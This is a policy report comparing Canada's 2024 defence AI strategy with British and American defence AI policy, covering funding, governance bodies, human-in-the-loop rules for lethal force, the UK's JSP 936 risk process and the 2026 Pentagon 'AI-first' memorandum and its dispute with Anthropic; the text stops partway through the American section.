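# Canada's defence AI strategy compared with those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia

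## Canada's 2024 strategy and what has followed it

In a defence AI strategy, a defence ministry sets out how it plans to adopt artificial intelligence and gives direction to its own staff and armed forces. The strategy creates no duties for anyone outside the ministry and provides no money, so its effect depends on the orders, funding and hiring that follow. Canada published its first in March 2024. The United Kingdom had published one in 2022, and the United States issued strategies in 2023 and in January 2026. Australia has several policies rather than a single strategy.

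This report compares the four countries on five points: ambition (what the government wants and by when), money and people, responsible AI, the bodies that govern AI inside the ministry, and interoperability with allies. Responsible AI refers to the rules and practices intended to keep military AI lawful, accountable, tested and under human authority, although the four countries define it differently. Requiring a human in the loop means that a person must take part in a decision before the system can carry it out. This is stricter than supervision, where the system acts by itself unless a person steps in. Interoperability is the ability of allied forces to share data, connect their systems and act together. Canada's main partners in this are the United States, other NATO members, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United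 States.

### The 2030 goal and the starting point

The civilian Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces (together, DND/CAF) issued Canada's strategy jointly. It committed both to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030, with AI in ordinary use in military operations and administration (Department of National Defence, 2024). Bill Matthews, the deputy minister, and General Wayne Eyre, the Chief of the Defence Staff, announced the strategy on 7 March 2024. In their note to staff that day, *DM/CDS Message*, they linked AI to rebuilding the forces, to new operational and corporate capabilities, and to staying interoperable with allies (Matthews and Eyre, 2024).

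The strategy contains no numerical test of what "AI-enabled" means, so the term could describe a force that used AI only to answer policy questions and schedule repairs, or one that used it to find targets. The minister, David McGuinty, nevertheless repeated the 2030 aim in the 2026–27 plan of the Department of National Defence (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney also told ministers in his 2025 mandate letter, reproduced in the Department of National Defence's *Deputy Minister of National Defence*, that government must become more productive by "deploying AI at scale".

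The department acknowledged in 2024 that its AI work was "fragmented", with each command acting independently, and that it had no roadmap for coordinating investment or building skills. Data was scattered across offices that were unwilling to share it because of security concerns, and overall data literacy was low. Members of the forces with AI skills described their specialisation as "career limiting" because they had to choose between staying in a technical field and pursuing promotion. Some left or moved to the reserves.

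Parts of the strategy's description of AI are now dated. It covers machine learning and generative AI but leaves out general AI, a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, on the grounds that experts disagreed about whether it would ever exist. A table of AI's weaknesses lists "cannot learn across problems", which was already doubtful for the large language models of 2024.

### The five lines of effort

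The department divided the work into five lines of effort. The main action under "fielding and employing AI" was to create an AI centre, a hub of expertise to speed up experiments, testing and use. The other three countries already had such centres. The department also promised an AI maturity assessment, a survey of how far each part of the organisation had got with AI, as the baseline for measuring later progress.

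Change management mainly meant moving decisions about AI down to the lowest appropriate level and rewarding people who experiment. This is in some tension with having a central hub. To resolve it, the department would let local leaders choose the adoption process that suited them from a set that the centre would write.

The main action under ethics, safety and trust was to develop ethics principles, a risk framework and operating practices for the whole life of an AI system. For talent and training, the department committed to reviewing which skills it needed and looking for less traditional ways to recruit, such as short exchanges with industry and universities, technical reserves, and hiring above entry level. The remaining line, partnerships, covered closer cooperation with the Five Eyes and NATO, simpler procurement, and common datasets on which allies could build compatible tools.

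Many of the verbs in these action lists are noncommittal, such as "review", "explore", "identify" and "contribute". The AI centre is the easiest item for an outsider to check.

A navy trial shows the sort of AI the department had in mind. In 2018 the Royal Canadian Navy asked the Centre for Operational Research and Analysis, part of the department's research agency, whether sensor data could predict breakdowns aboard ship. A monitoring system on each ship already recorded the condition of the machinery every half second. The researchers averaged three years of data from four systems (the propulsion diesel engine, the diesel generator, the shaft line with its propellers, and the gear box) over five-minute intervals. They labelled each stretch as normal or preceding a failure, and checked the failures against maintenance logs and deficiency reports.

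They then trained autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. Such a network typically rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. In the first results, the algorithms predicted the need for repair up to a week ahead 75 percent of the time. They also produced false positives, but the department did not say how often. Breakdowns are rare compared with normal running, so even a low false-positive rate could produce more false alarms than real ones and send crews looking for faults that do not exist. The department concluded only that the method deserved further testing.

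The strategy's other worked example is even more modest: a chatbot, built by a data science team, that answers questions about military dress policy and points the user to the relevant passage. Its developers put its accuracy at over 90 percent, but as of 2024 it had run only in test environments.

### Responsible AI: what the strategy settled and what it postponed

The strategy allows minimal human involvement where the risk is low, but its firmest rule is that "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop" (Department of National Defence). The main text does not define "in the loop", which leaves open whether the rule is met in practice when software finds and ranks targets and an officer approves the list in a few seconds. The officer is formally in the loop, but whether they have exercised any judgement depends on how much time, information and training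 the forces provide, and the strategy sets no minimum for these.

Beyond lethal force, the department required "equal billing" for ethical, security and technical concerns, from a system's design to its retirement. Staff must justify and document any decision to let AI assist human judgement, and must be able to trace and explain the result. At every stage, they must also apply Gender-Based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy or system affects different groups of people. For a machine learning system, this largely means checking whether biased data would lead to worse outcomes for some groups.

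The strategy also commits DND/CAF to following rules that others wrote, including the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the accompanying Algorithmic Impact Assessments, which rate the risk a system poses to people's rights, health and economic interests. The department conceded, though, that some defence uses may fall outside the policy of the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments. In those cases, the heads of the main defence branches are to work out guidance together, so the department would be writing its own rules. It did undertake to respond to guidance from outside reviewers, among them a committee of parliamentarians, the national security review agency and the privacy commissioner.

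Another outside source is NATO, which adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, roughly, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The Canadian strategy mentions the principles as an example of standards that Canada will help to develop and integrate, but does not adopt them as its own. They are in any case general. *Charting the way forward*, a study of the principles of Canada's allies by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, found no specific blueprint for responsible AI in defence, but did find growing acceptance that human judgement must have an appropriate role.

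In March 2024 Canada had a rule on lethal force, a list of applicable laws and policies, and a set of procedural requirements. It did not yet have ethics principles or a risk framework for defence AI, and it assigned the new AI centre to lead the work on them. The department had observed that many organisations write AI ethics principles but fail to explain how to put them into practice, whereas Canada set out procedures before it had principles.

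### The AI Centre and the documents that were to follow

The DND/CAF AI Centre opened in the summer of 2024, within months of the strategy. According to the Department of National Defence's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026), its task is to execute the strategy and give direction on AI across the organisation. It promotes responsible use, supports experiments, works on risk management and teaches basic AI literacy. It also keeps an AI Project Inventory, a central record meant to let teams reuse each other's work and to help with oversight. The inventory is a sensible first tool for an organisation that had called its own efforts fragmented, but the department did not say how many projects the inventory holds or how many have reached operational use.

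The centre sits inside the Digital Services Group, which runs the Department of National Defence's information technology. The department's *What we do* lists AI among the group's areas, along with data and analytics, information management, business software and digital products. This puts AI close to the data and networks it needs, but the group must divide its attention between AI and work such as payroll systems and software licences.

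The centre also convenes an annual conference. The *AI in Defence Conference* (2026) programme for 9 and 10 February included sessions on speeding up AI integration across defence and on building partnerships and a culture of responsible innovation. A story in the Department of National Defence's *Defence Team News* (2026) called the department's AI in Defence conference "inaugural". Some work has also taken place outside the centre. In October 2025, a Canadian Army team showed an AI-powered cyber defence system at a NATO innovation event in Istanbul, as Breault (2026) reported in *AI and Digital Defence*.

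The strategy promised a staged implementation plan with timelines, milestones and performance indicators, and made the Digital Transformation Office responsible for it. By May 2024 the new Digital Services Group was taking over that office's mandate. There is no public trace of the plan or the ethics principles. When the department described the centre's work in June 2026, it did not mention the maturity assessment or the performance indicators.

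All of these may exist internally. The department has said the centre provides responsible AI frameworks and is developing governance frameworks and implementation guidance, and it directs staff to an internal SharePoint site for them. A project team inside DND/CAF may therefore have what it needs. But Parliament, Canadian companies and the public cannot tell how much progress DND/CAF has made towards its 2030 goal, because the goal has no numerical test and no published baseline.

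### Money

The department wrote in the strategy that AI "requires funding" and that programmes should estimate the cost of its data, computing and staff from the start. It gave no figure for the total or for any line of effort.

The nearest available figures cover all of the Digital Services Group's work, from cyber security to pay systems, and do not show the AI Centre's share. The Department of National Defence's *Overview of Level 1 Organizational Mandates and Priorities*, a briefing that appears to date from 2025, gives the group 4,265 employees and a budget of $718 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). The group reported that it lacked the resources to maintain what it already had, and needed about $200 million more a year to deal with ageing systems and provide proper support. It wanted a further $100 million a year for new foundations, including a data integration layer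 and cloud computing that could handle material up to Top Secret. Together the two requests would raise its budget by about 40 percent.

The second request bears directly on AI, although neither is for AI itself. In 2024 the department made good data and secure cloud infrastructure the first condition for carrying out the strategy. A year or so later, the group responsible for both was still asking for the money to build them. The same briefing lists emerging technologies that the group wanted to invest in but could not fund. The list contains 5G and 6G networks, quantum technology and cyber capabilities, but not AI.

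Overall defence spending has grown quickly. In its 2025–26 departmental plan, the Department of National Defence expected to spend $35.67 billion. Actual spending was probably higher, because in June 2025 the government committed to spending 2 percent of GDP on defence by 31 March 2026, up from an estimated 1.45 percent in 2024–25. (These percentages use NATO's definition, which also counts some spending by other departments.) The department plans to spend $51.7 billion in 2026–27, including nearly $4 billion for the Coast Guard, which joined the defence portfolio in 2025.

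It is unclear how much of this will go to AI. Budget 2025 set aside more than $81 billion over several years to rebuild and re-equip the forces, but the department divides its planned spending among eight core responsibilities, none of which is AI. The Defence Industrial Strategy of February 2026 has raised expectations further. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026) described AI as a critical part of that strategy, and interpreted this as a sign that Ottawa now regards AI as a national security necessity and no longer as a speculative investment. Canada has more money for defence than when Matthews and Eyre signed the AI strategy, but it has not shown how much is for the 2030 goal.

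### Keeping up with allies

The strategy reflects a persistent fear that Canada will fall behind its allies. Matthews and Eyre wrote in the foreword that Canada had to keep sharing "a common operating picture" with them, meaning a single up-to-date view of where friendly and hostile forces are and what they are doing. If allied forces use AI to sense, decide and act faster, a slower partner becomes a burden on them. Matthews and Eyre warned that Canada could lose its "credibility and relevance as a fighting force".

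The problem is clearest in NORAD, the command through which Canada and the United States monitor and defend North American airspace. Canada is developing a system called Pan-Domain Command and Control alongside the American Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Both use cloud computing, AI and machine learning to connect sensors and commanders on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The two systems have to exchange data reliably for NORAD to work as a single command.

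Sharing information with allies creates a legal difficulty. The Department of National Defence expected the AI that Canadian forces use on operations, including AI-enabled information from allies, to attract scrutiny. It therefore called for "additional attention" by operational authorities to make sure that such information is in line with Canadian law and policy. This is weaker than requiring Canadian forces to refuse information that fails the test, and it is hard to apply. An officer who receives a target location over an allied network may not know that a model produced it, let alone what data the model was trained on. Officers will also have less time to check as Canada connects more closely to faster allies.

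Canada's relations with the United States, its most important ally, have changed since 2024. Canada joined NATO's innovation fund in November 2026, and *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US* (Tucker, 2026) called the move a pointed reaction to the Trump administration's dwindling cooperation. Canada is also the first country outside the European Union to join the EU's €150 billion SAFE programme, which lets Canadian firms bid for its defence contracts, as RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* explains. The 2024 strategy treated interoperability mainly as a matter of keeping pace with allies, but Canada now also has to decide which partners to build for first.

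### What critics have asked for

Reactions in 2024 were mixed. CBC's *New DND strategy warns Canadian military's approach to artificial intelligence 'fragmented'* reported that some technology and civil society experts had expected more clarity on where Canada stood and how far it was prepared to go. The rule on lethal force addresses part of this complaint, but its missing definition leaves much of the complaint unresolved.

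An article in Policy Options (2025), a Canadian policy magazine, was more specific. It urged the government to renounce any AI-assisted weapon that could select and attack people unless a person had made the decision, and to argue for that position in NATO and at the United Nations. It also called for a public directive on military AI, with testing requirements, controls on engagement and accountability mechanisms. These proposals differ from the strategy more in form than in substance, since both require human involvement before lethal force is used. A directive would bind the forces in more detail, and publishing it would let outsiders check whether they comply. The article also argued that companies and allies need to know which safeguards Canada expects, and a framework on an internal website is of little use to them.

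The Department of National Defence said in June 2026 that the AI Centre works through "established governance aligned with legal, ethical, and policy requirements". This partly responds to critics, but they have to take it on trust.

Other commentators have worried more about delivery than about limits. Salt (2025), in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*, written for the Ottawa group Triple Helix after a conference on the subject, called the strategy "ambitious" and treated adoption of AI by armed forces as settled, with the depth of integration still open. RUSI, a British defence research institute, argued that Canada and the United Kingdom have both often struggled to turn their advantages in AI into practical deployments, and that they should work together because neither has the scale to manage alone. Canada's record since 2024 fits RUSI's description fairly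 well. The country has a centre, an inventory and a conference, but there is little public evidence of AI in routine operational use.

*Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, argues that the national AI strategy of June 2026 largely treats AI as a domestic economic matter, while other governments treat it as a source of strategic advantage. This criticism does not apply to the defence strategy, in which allies and adversaries are the main reason to act. But it does suggest that the national strategy offers DND/CAF little guidance on military AI abroad. *Governing Military AI*, published in November 2026 by the Centre for International Policy Studies at the University of Ottawa, calls governing military AI a test of Canada's statecraft as a middle power.

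## The United Kingdom: the 2022 strategy and the rules that put it into practice

The British Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022, 21 months before Canada's. It issued a companion policy on responsible use the same month, and in 2024 it issued a directive for staff on how to apply that policy.

### Ambition: the best "for our size"

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) sets out a vision of being the world's "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size" in terms of AI. "Effective" means delivering "battle-winning capability" and working well with allies and British AI companies. "Efficient" covers productivity gains in operations and administration. "Trusted" means that the public, partners and the ministry's own people are confident that its AI is safe and used lawfully and ethically. "Influential"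 means shaping how AI develops around the world.

"For our size" is a realistic limit for a country that cannot match American or Chinese spending, but it makes the aim hard to test. The ministry did not specify the countries it would compare itself with, the measures it would use, or a deadline. Canada set a date for becoming AI-enabled, but it also gave no test for whether it had met that goal.

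Four objectives follow from the vision. One is to become an "AI ready" organisation, for which the ministry planned to appoint a head of the AI profession, create career paths for specialists and consider paying them a premium. All senior leaders would need a basic understanding of AI. Where appropriate, military operators of AI would hold licences and renew them periodically.

The second objective is to adopt AI "at pace and scale". The Ministry of Defence distinguished "AI Now", mature technology that branches can buy or adapt quickly, from "AI Next", research into future military systems. It already had more than 200 AI-related research programmes. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a planning tool that analyses terrain and other data. The ministry reported that the tool saved significant time and produced results at least as good as the human team's, but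 gave no figures. Another project, SPOTTER, uses neural networks to find objects in classified satellite images. Both are closer to combat than the two examples in Canada's strategy, a maintenance predictor and a chatbot for dress policy.

The third objective is a stronger national AI industry. The ministry offered companies clearer requirements, simpler procurement, and better access to its data and test facilities. The government has since also invested directly. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) announced in November that two state funds had invested in Agon, a British defence AI firm. In December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of a scheme that backs British AI companies.

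The last objective is to influence global AI development, mainly through United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and codes of conduct with other states. This objective includes a promise to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons "at all times".

### Five principles and a flexible rule on weapons

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) contains five ethical principles, which the ministry developed over 18 months with a government data ethics centre and more than 100 experts:

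- **Human-centricity:** teams must assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of an attack.
- **Responsibility:** people remain accountable for outcomes, and the means of human control must be clear.
- **Understanding:** those who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must act to reduce unintended bias and harm.
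- **Reliability:** systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon system that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This could be live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The ministry's example is a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. The ministry also stated that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

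Under the British policy, a weapon could fire without anyone approving the shot and still not count as "fully autonomous", provided that people had set suitable limits on where, when and at what it could fire. Canada's rule that a human must always be in the loop when lethal force is used is stricter as written. The British policy is more open about missile defence, where Canada's rule may be hard to follow, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides what is appropriate.

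### JSP 936: who must do what

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936 (for Joint Service Publication), specifies whose approval a project team needs, which the principles did not. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. The directive covers AI used for purposes ranging from intelligence and command systems to human resources, but excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk use of office assistants.

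Each main branch of the ministry, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, who makes sure that the branch has proper assurance and clear accountability for its AI projects. The branch's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

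Each project team must assess ethical risk at the start, and again if a material change to the project alters the risk. The team gives the risk one of five ratings, based on both the likelihood and impact of harm. The branch handles minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to defence-wide oversight, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

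The deciding rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place and working as intended. This rewards teams for making systems safer, but a team that overestimates its safeguards can receive a lower rating and less senior scrutiny.

Suppose, for example, that the ministry's research laboratory is developing software for the Army that analyses drone video, picks out armoured vehicles and recommends which to attack first. An officer then decides whether to fire.

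1. The team identifies its responsible AI officer and takes legal advice. It lists the people the software could affect, including operators and civilians near the targets, and defines the conditions in which it should work.
2. The team assesses the risk. The training footage comes mostly from deserts, so in a European winter the software might mistake a snow-covered tractor for an armoured vehicle, and a tired officer might accept the recommendation. The team rates this risk as severe.
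3. The team adds winter footage, tests the software on separate data, restricts it to certain areas and requires a second source of information before any attack. If the residual risk falls to major, the project goes to a defence-wide committee. If it remains severe, the Second Permanent Secretary decides. In that case the team must also refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI policy, and notify the Defence AI Centre.
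4. When the laboratory hands the software over, the Army's responsible AI officer must understand and accept the risk. If the software later behaves outside acceptable limits, the Army must take it out of use until a review at the appropriate level.

The Ministry of Defence called JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams may depart from requirements that their system cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk, and older systems need to comply only as far as possible. The ministry left the detailed method for scoring risk to a second part and circulated early versions internally, so the public directive does not show where the boundary between "major" and "severe" lies.

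### The Defence AI Centre and the 2025–26 reorganisation

The 2022 strategy gives AI "no single overall owner". The AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on matters such as ethics and risk thresholds. The Defence AI Centre, which began work in April 2022, leads on technical questions. It sets standards, provides shared tools and expertise, and can run projects that cut across the services. But the branches own most projects, and the centre mainly advises them. JSP 936 gives the centre no power to approve or block a high-risk system.

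An AI Ethics Advisory Panel offers outside scrutiny but has no decision-making powers. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2022 that the panel had played no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons, where outside scrutiny would arguably matter most.

The AI centre has since moved to a new part of the ministry. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament set out plans to bring the digital organisation, the research laboratory and the main procurement bodies together under a National Armaments Director (NAD). The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires* indicates that the new group was complete by April 2026. The group's chief digital and information officer leads more than 3,000 specialists and oversees the AI centre and Taskforce RAID, a new team for getting AI to front-line forces quickly, according to the ministry's *NAD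 Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*. Canada's AI centre also sits inside its department's digital organisation, but the British one now shares a chain of command with the people who buy equipment.

### Money

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made AI and autonomous systems central to British defence plans. Its most prominent digital commitment was more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, which would pass information from satellites, aircraft and drones to soldiers so they could strike sooner, as the BBC's *UK turns to AI and drones for new battlefield strategy* reported. The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* also announced a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command.

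The Defence Investment Plan, which funds the review, came out on 30 June 2026. It had been due the previous autumn, according to the trade body techUK (2026). The Ministry of Defence listed three main digital sums: £5.5 billion for the "Digital Backbone" of shared networks, computing and data; £1.8 billion for the targeting web; and more than £200 million for AI capabilities. It also listed £100 million for Project FRONTIER AI, which supplies software to support decisions, but did not make clear whether this is part of the £200 million. Janes, a defence publisher, also reported £4.3 billion for science, innovation and technology, and gave the period as the four financial years from 2026–27. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* promised £5 billion for drones, many of which will presumably use AI.

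Other estimates differ widely. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), from Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against drone warfare, put military AI at over £5 billion, about 25 times the ministry's £200 million. That estimate may have included AI inside larger programmes. techUK's *DefTech and the DIP* put the Digital Backbone at only £1.8 billion to 2030. The ministry's figure is therefore best read as a minimum for funding labelled as AI, though Canada has published no such figure at all.

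The plan covers £298 billion of defence spending over four years, and £200 million is less than 0.1 percent of that. Drone Wars UK gave annual spending as £54 billion in 2024, rising to £80 billion in 2029, and called this a 27 percent increase. These figures are inconsistent, since a 27 percent rise to £80 billion would have to start from about £63 billion. Total spending in 2025–26 was probably between £54 billion and £63 billion. AI also has to compete with basic needs for funding. A House of Lords Library briefing cited the review's argument that parts of the armed forces had been "hollowed out".

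### Skills and progress by late 2025

The responsible AI officers started slowly. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe them as "in the foothills", still working out how to staff the task and fit it into existing procedures.

A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported that 17 organisations, including the three services, the nuclear weapons establishment and the ministry's police, had named an officer. Over half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and a minority were not yet using AI. The ministry said its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Every officer said the biggest problem was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Without them, an organisation cannot easily tell a good AI product from a poor one, or check a supplier's evidence. Officers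 also wanted more consistent contract terms.

The Commons Defence Committee had examined the same shortage in its 2025 inquiry into AI capacity and expertise in defence. The Ministry of Defence pointed to the government's reply to the committee for more detail on training and central guidance.

The progress report is the ministry's self-assessment, and it gives no count of AI systems, risk ratings, or projects that officials refused or stopped. It shows that the officers exist, but not that they have changed any decision. Practical guidance has continued to appear, including an AI practitioner's handbook first promised in 2022. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook covers a system's whole life and shows suppliers what evidence the ministry expects.

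### Working with allies

The Ministry of Defence called its approach to AI "International by Design", though few of its commitments to work with allies had deadlines. It named the United States as its top priority for joint research and development, and planned for the Defence AI Centre to work with the Pentagon's new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It would support common standards and a network of AI test centres through NATO. It also promised to expand work on AI with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, bilaterally and through the Five Eyes, and to cooperate through AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and the United States.

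JSP 936 sets firmer legal and ethical requirements for interoperability. When British forces use AI or related data from another country, the responsible AI officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. When the UK shares its own AI, the officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. Canada asked only for "additional attention" to AI-enabled information from allies. The British rule is clearer about who must check, but that officer may find it as hard as the Canadians would to learn how an American model was trained.

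### The contrast with Canada

The British principles took 29 months to become binding internal procedure, from June 2022 to the public version of JSP 936 in November 2024. The directive binds the ministry's staff as policy, not law, and the ministry polices its own compliance. Canada had published no equivalent by December 2026, 33 months after its strategy, so a Canadian company or member of Parliament cannot look up who has to approve a high-risk system, as their British counterparts can.

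## The United States: from the 2023 strategy to the "AI-first" order of 2026

Canada published its defence AI strategy in March 2024, four months after the United States published its own. In January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, changed course with a six-page memorandum that puts speed first. Canada planned its cooperation with American forces before this change and now has to carry it out under the new memorandum.

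### The 2023 strategy

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) aims for "decision advantage", which roughly means making better decisions faster than an opponent. The Pentagon described this advantage in terms of five outcomes: a clear understanding of the battlefield, adaptable planning and use of forces, fast and precise "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), resilient supply and maintenance, and efficient administration.

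The strategy arranges the work as a pyramid, the "AI hierarchy of needs", with good data at the base. The middle layer is analytics, the measurements and charts that show leaders what is happening in their area and which factors matter. The top layer is responsible AI, meaning AI that follows the Pentagon's ethical principles and produces better and faster results. For instance, an army that wants to predict when its trucks will break down first needs reliable repair records, then figures on which parts fail and why, and finally a model.

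Six goals support the pyramid: better data management, useful tools for offices and fighting units, stronger governance with fewer policy barriers, shared computing infrastructure, partnerships, and digital talent. Under the talent goal, the Pentagon promised to avoid penalising people who choose unusual careers. Canadian specialists had called the same problem "career limiting".

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), a central office created in 2022, leads delivery, but the services, commands and agencies do most of the work in ways that suit their own data and missions. Each had 60 days to name a responsible office. The main exception to this federated approach is AI development platforms, which the Pentagon wanted to centralise because so few people know how to build safe and reliable systems.

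Like Canada's strategy, the American one has no numerical test of success. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, the Pentagon left performance measures to later guidance, which the CDAO shared in March 2024.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the whole Department of War to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) requires staff to ask how they would have designed a task if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to redesign it, rather than just add AI to existing work.

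Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show the way:

- **Swarm Forge:** elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network:** AI agents support battle management, from planning a campaign to striking a target.
- **Ender's Foundry:** faster and better simulations of combat.
- **Open Arsenal:** technical intelligence becomes new weapons "in hours not years".
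- **Project Grant:** deterrence moves from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure", a phrase Hegseth did not explain.
- **GenAI.mil:** three million military and civilian staff get access to leading commercial models.
- **Enterprise Agents:** a playbook for using AI agents in office work.

Each project has one accountable leader and reports monthly to the deputy secretary. Each had six months to give a first demonstration with real users. Every service, command and agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow these.

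Two further orders affect the whole Pentagon. AI suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, which is now a primary criterion for buying models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth listed testing, certification, security approvals and contracting among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. He did not require the board to publish its waivers.

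By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. That is over 40 percent of the intended users after five months, far beyond anything Canada has reported. The department also said the platform had cut many tasks "from months to days", but gave no examples.

### What is left of the 2023 strategy

Hegseth did not mention or cancel the 2023 strategy, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. The memorandum therefore presumably overrides the strategy where they conflict.

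The 2026 order keeps the 2023 strategy's emphasis on data. Hegseth enforced data rules dating from 2021 and gave every component 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data. The CDAO can now order the release of data to any cleared user with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify its decision. This gives the CDAO much more power than the British Defence AI Centre has. The order also keeps open system designs, which let the Pentagon replace one supplier's software with another's. The services and agencies still deliver projects, which the CDAO now ranks by speed and impact.

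The biggest change is to governance. In 2023 the Pentagon wanted both to strengthen governance and to remove barriers, building consensus among its many parts. The memorandum keeps only the aim of removing barriers. The 2023 strategy also sought speed. It called for deployment in hours or days and expected to manage risk by learning from use. But it treated sound testing as essential to responsible AI, whereas Hegseth listed testing among the possible "blockers".

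### Responsible AI before and after

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*. AI must be responsible (people use judgement and remain accountable), equitable (staff work to reduce unintended bias), traceable (staff understand the system and can audit it), reliable (it has passed tests for a defined use) and governable (people can switch it off). In 2022 the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway turned these principles into 64 lines of effort, each assigned to an office. The Pathway presents responsibility as a way to adopt AI faster, because people are readier to use systems they trust.

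Hegseth's section on the subject has the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It does not mention the five principles, so they formally remain in place, but it adds new requirements. Models must be free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. All contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Elsewhere Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

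The Pentagon's main argument for the clause is that no company should "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Parnell also said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. A supplier that disapproves of an operation might also restrict its model in the middle of it, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position.

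Critics reply that the law is too weak a limit. One is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the AI company at the centre of the dispute. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to defence. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office warned that the tools could be misused and complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress and the public how it uses them.

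If Parnell's assurances are accurate, the two sides disagree less about particular uses than about who may rule them out. But a spokesman's assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract term. American rules on weapons are also looser than Canada's. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is closer to British policy than to Canada's human-in-the-loop policy. Because the directive is policy rather than statute, the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it, as the memorandum is worded.

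The United States has also become less willing to sign international texts on military AI. All four countries endorsed the American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Canada and the United Kingdom endorsed the closing text and the United States declined. None of these documents is legally binding.

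### How the AI companies responded

Anthropic was already supplying its model, Claude, for classified work under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. That week more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

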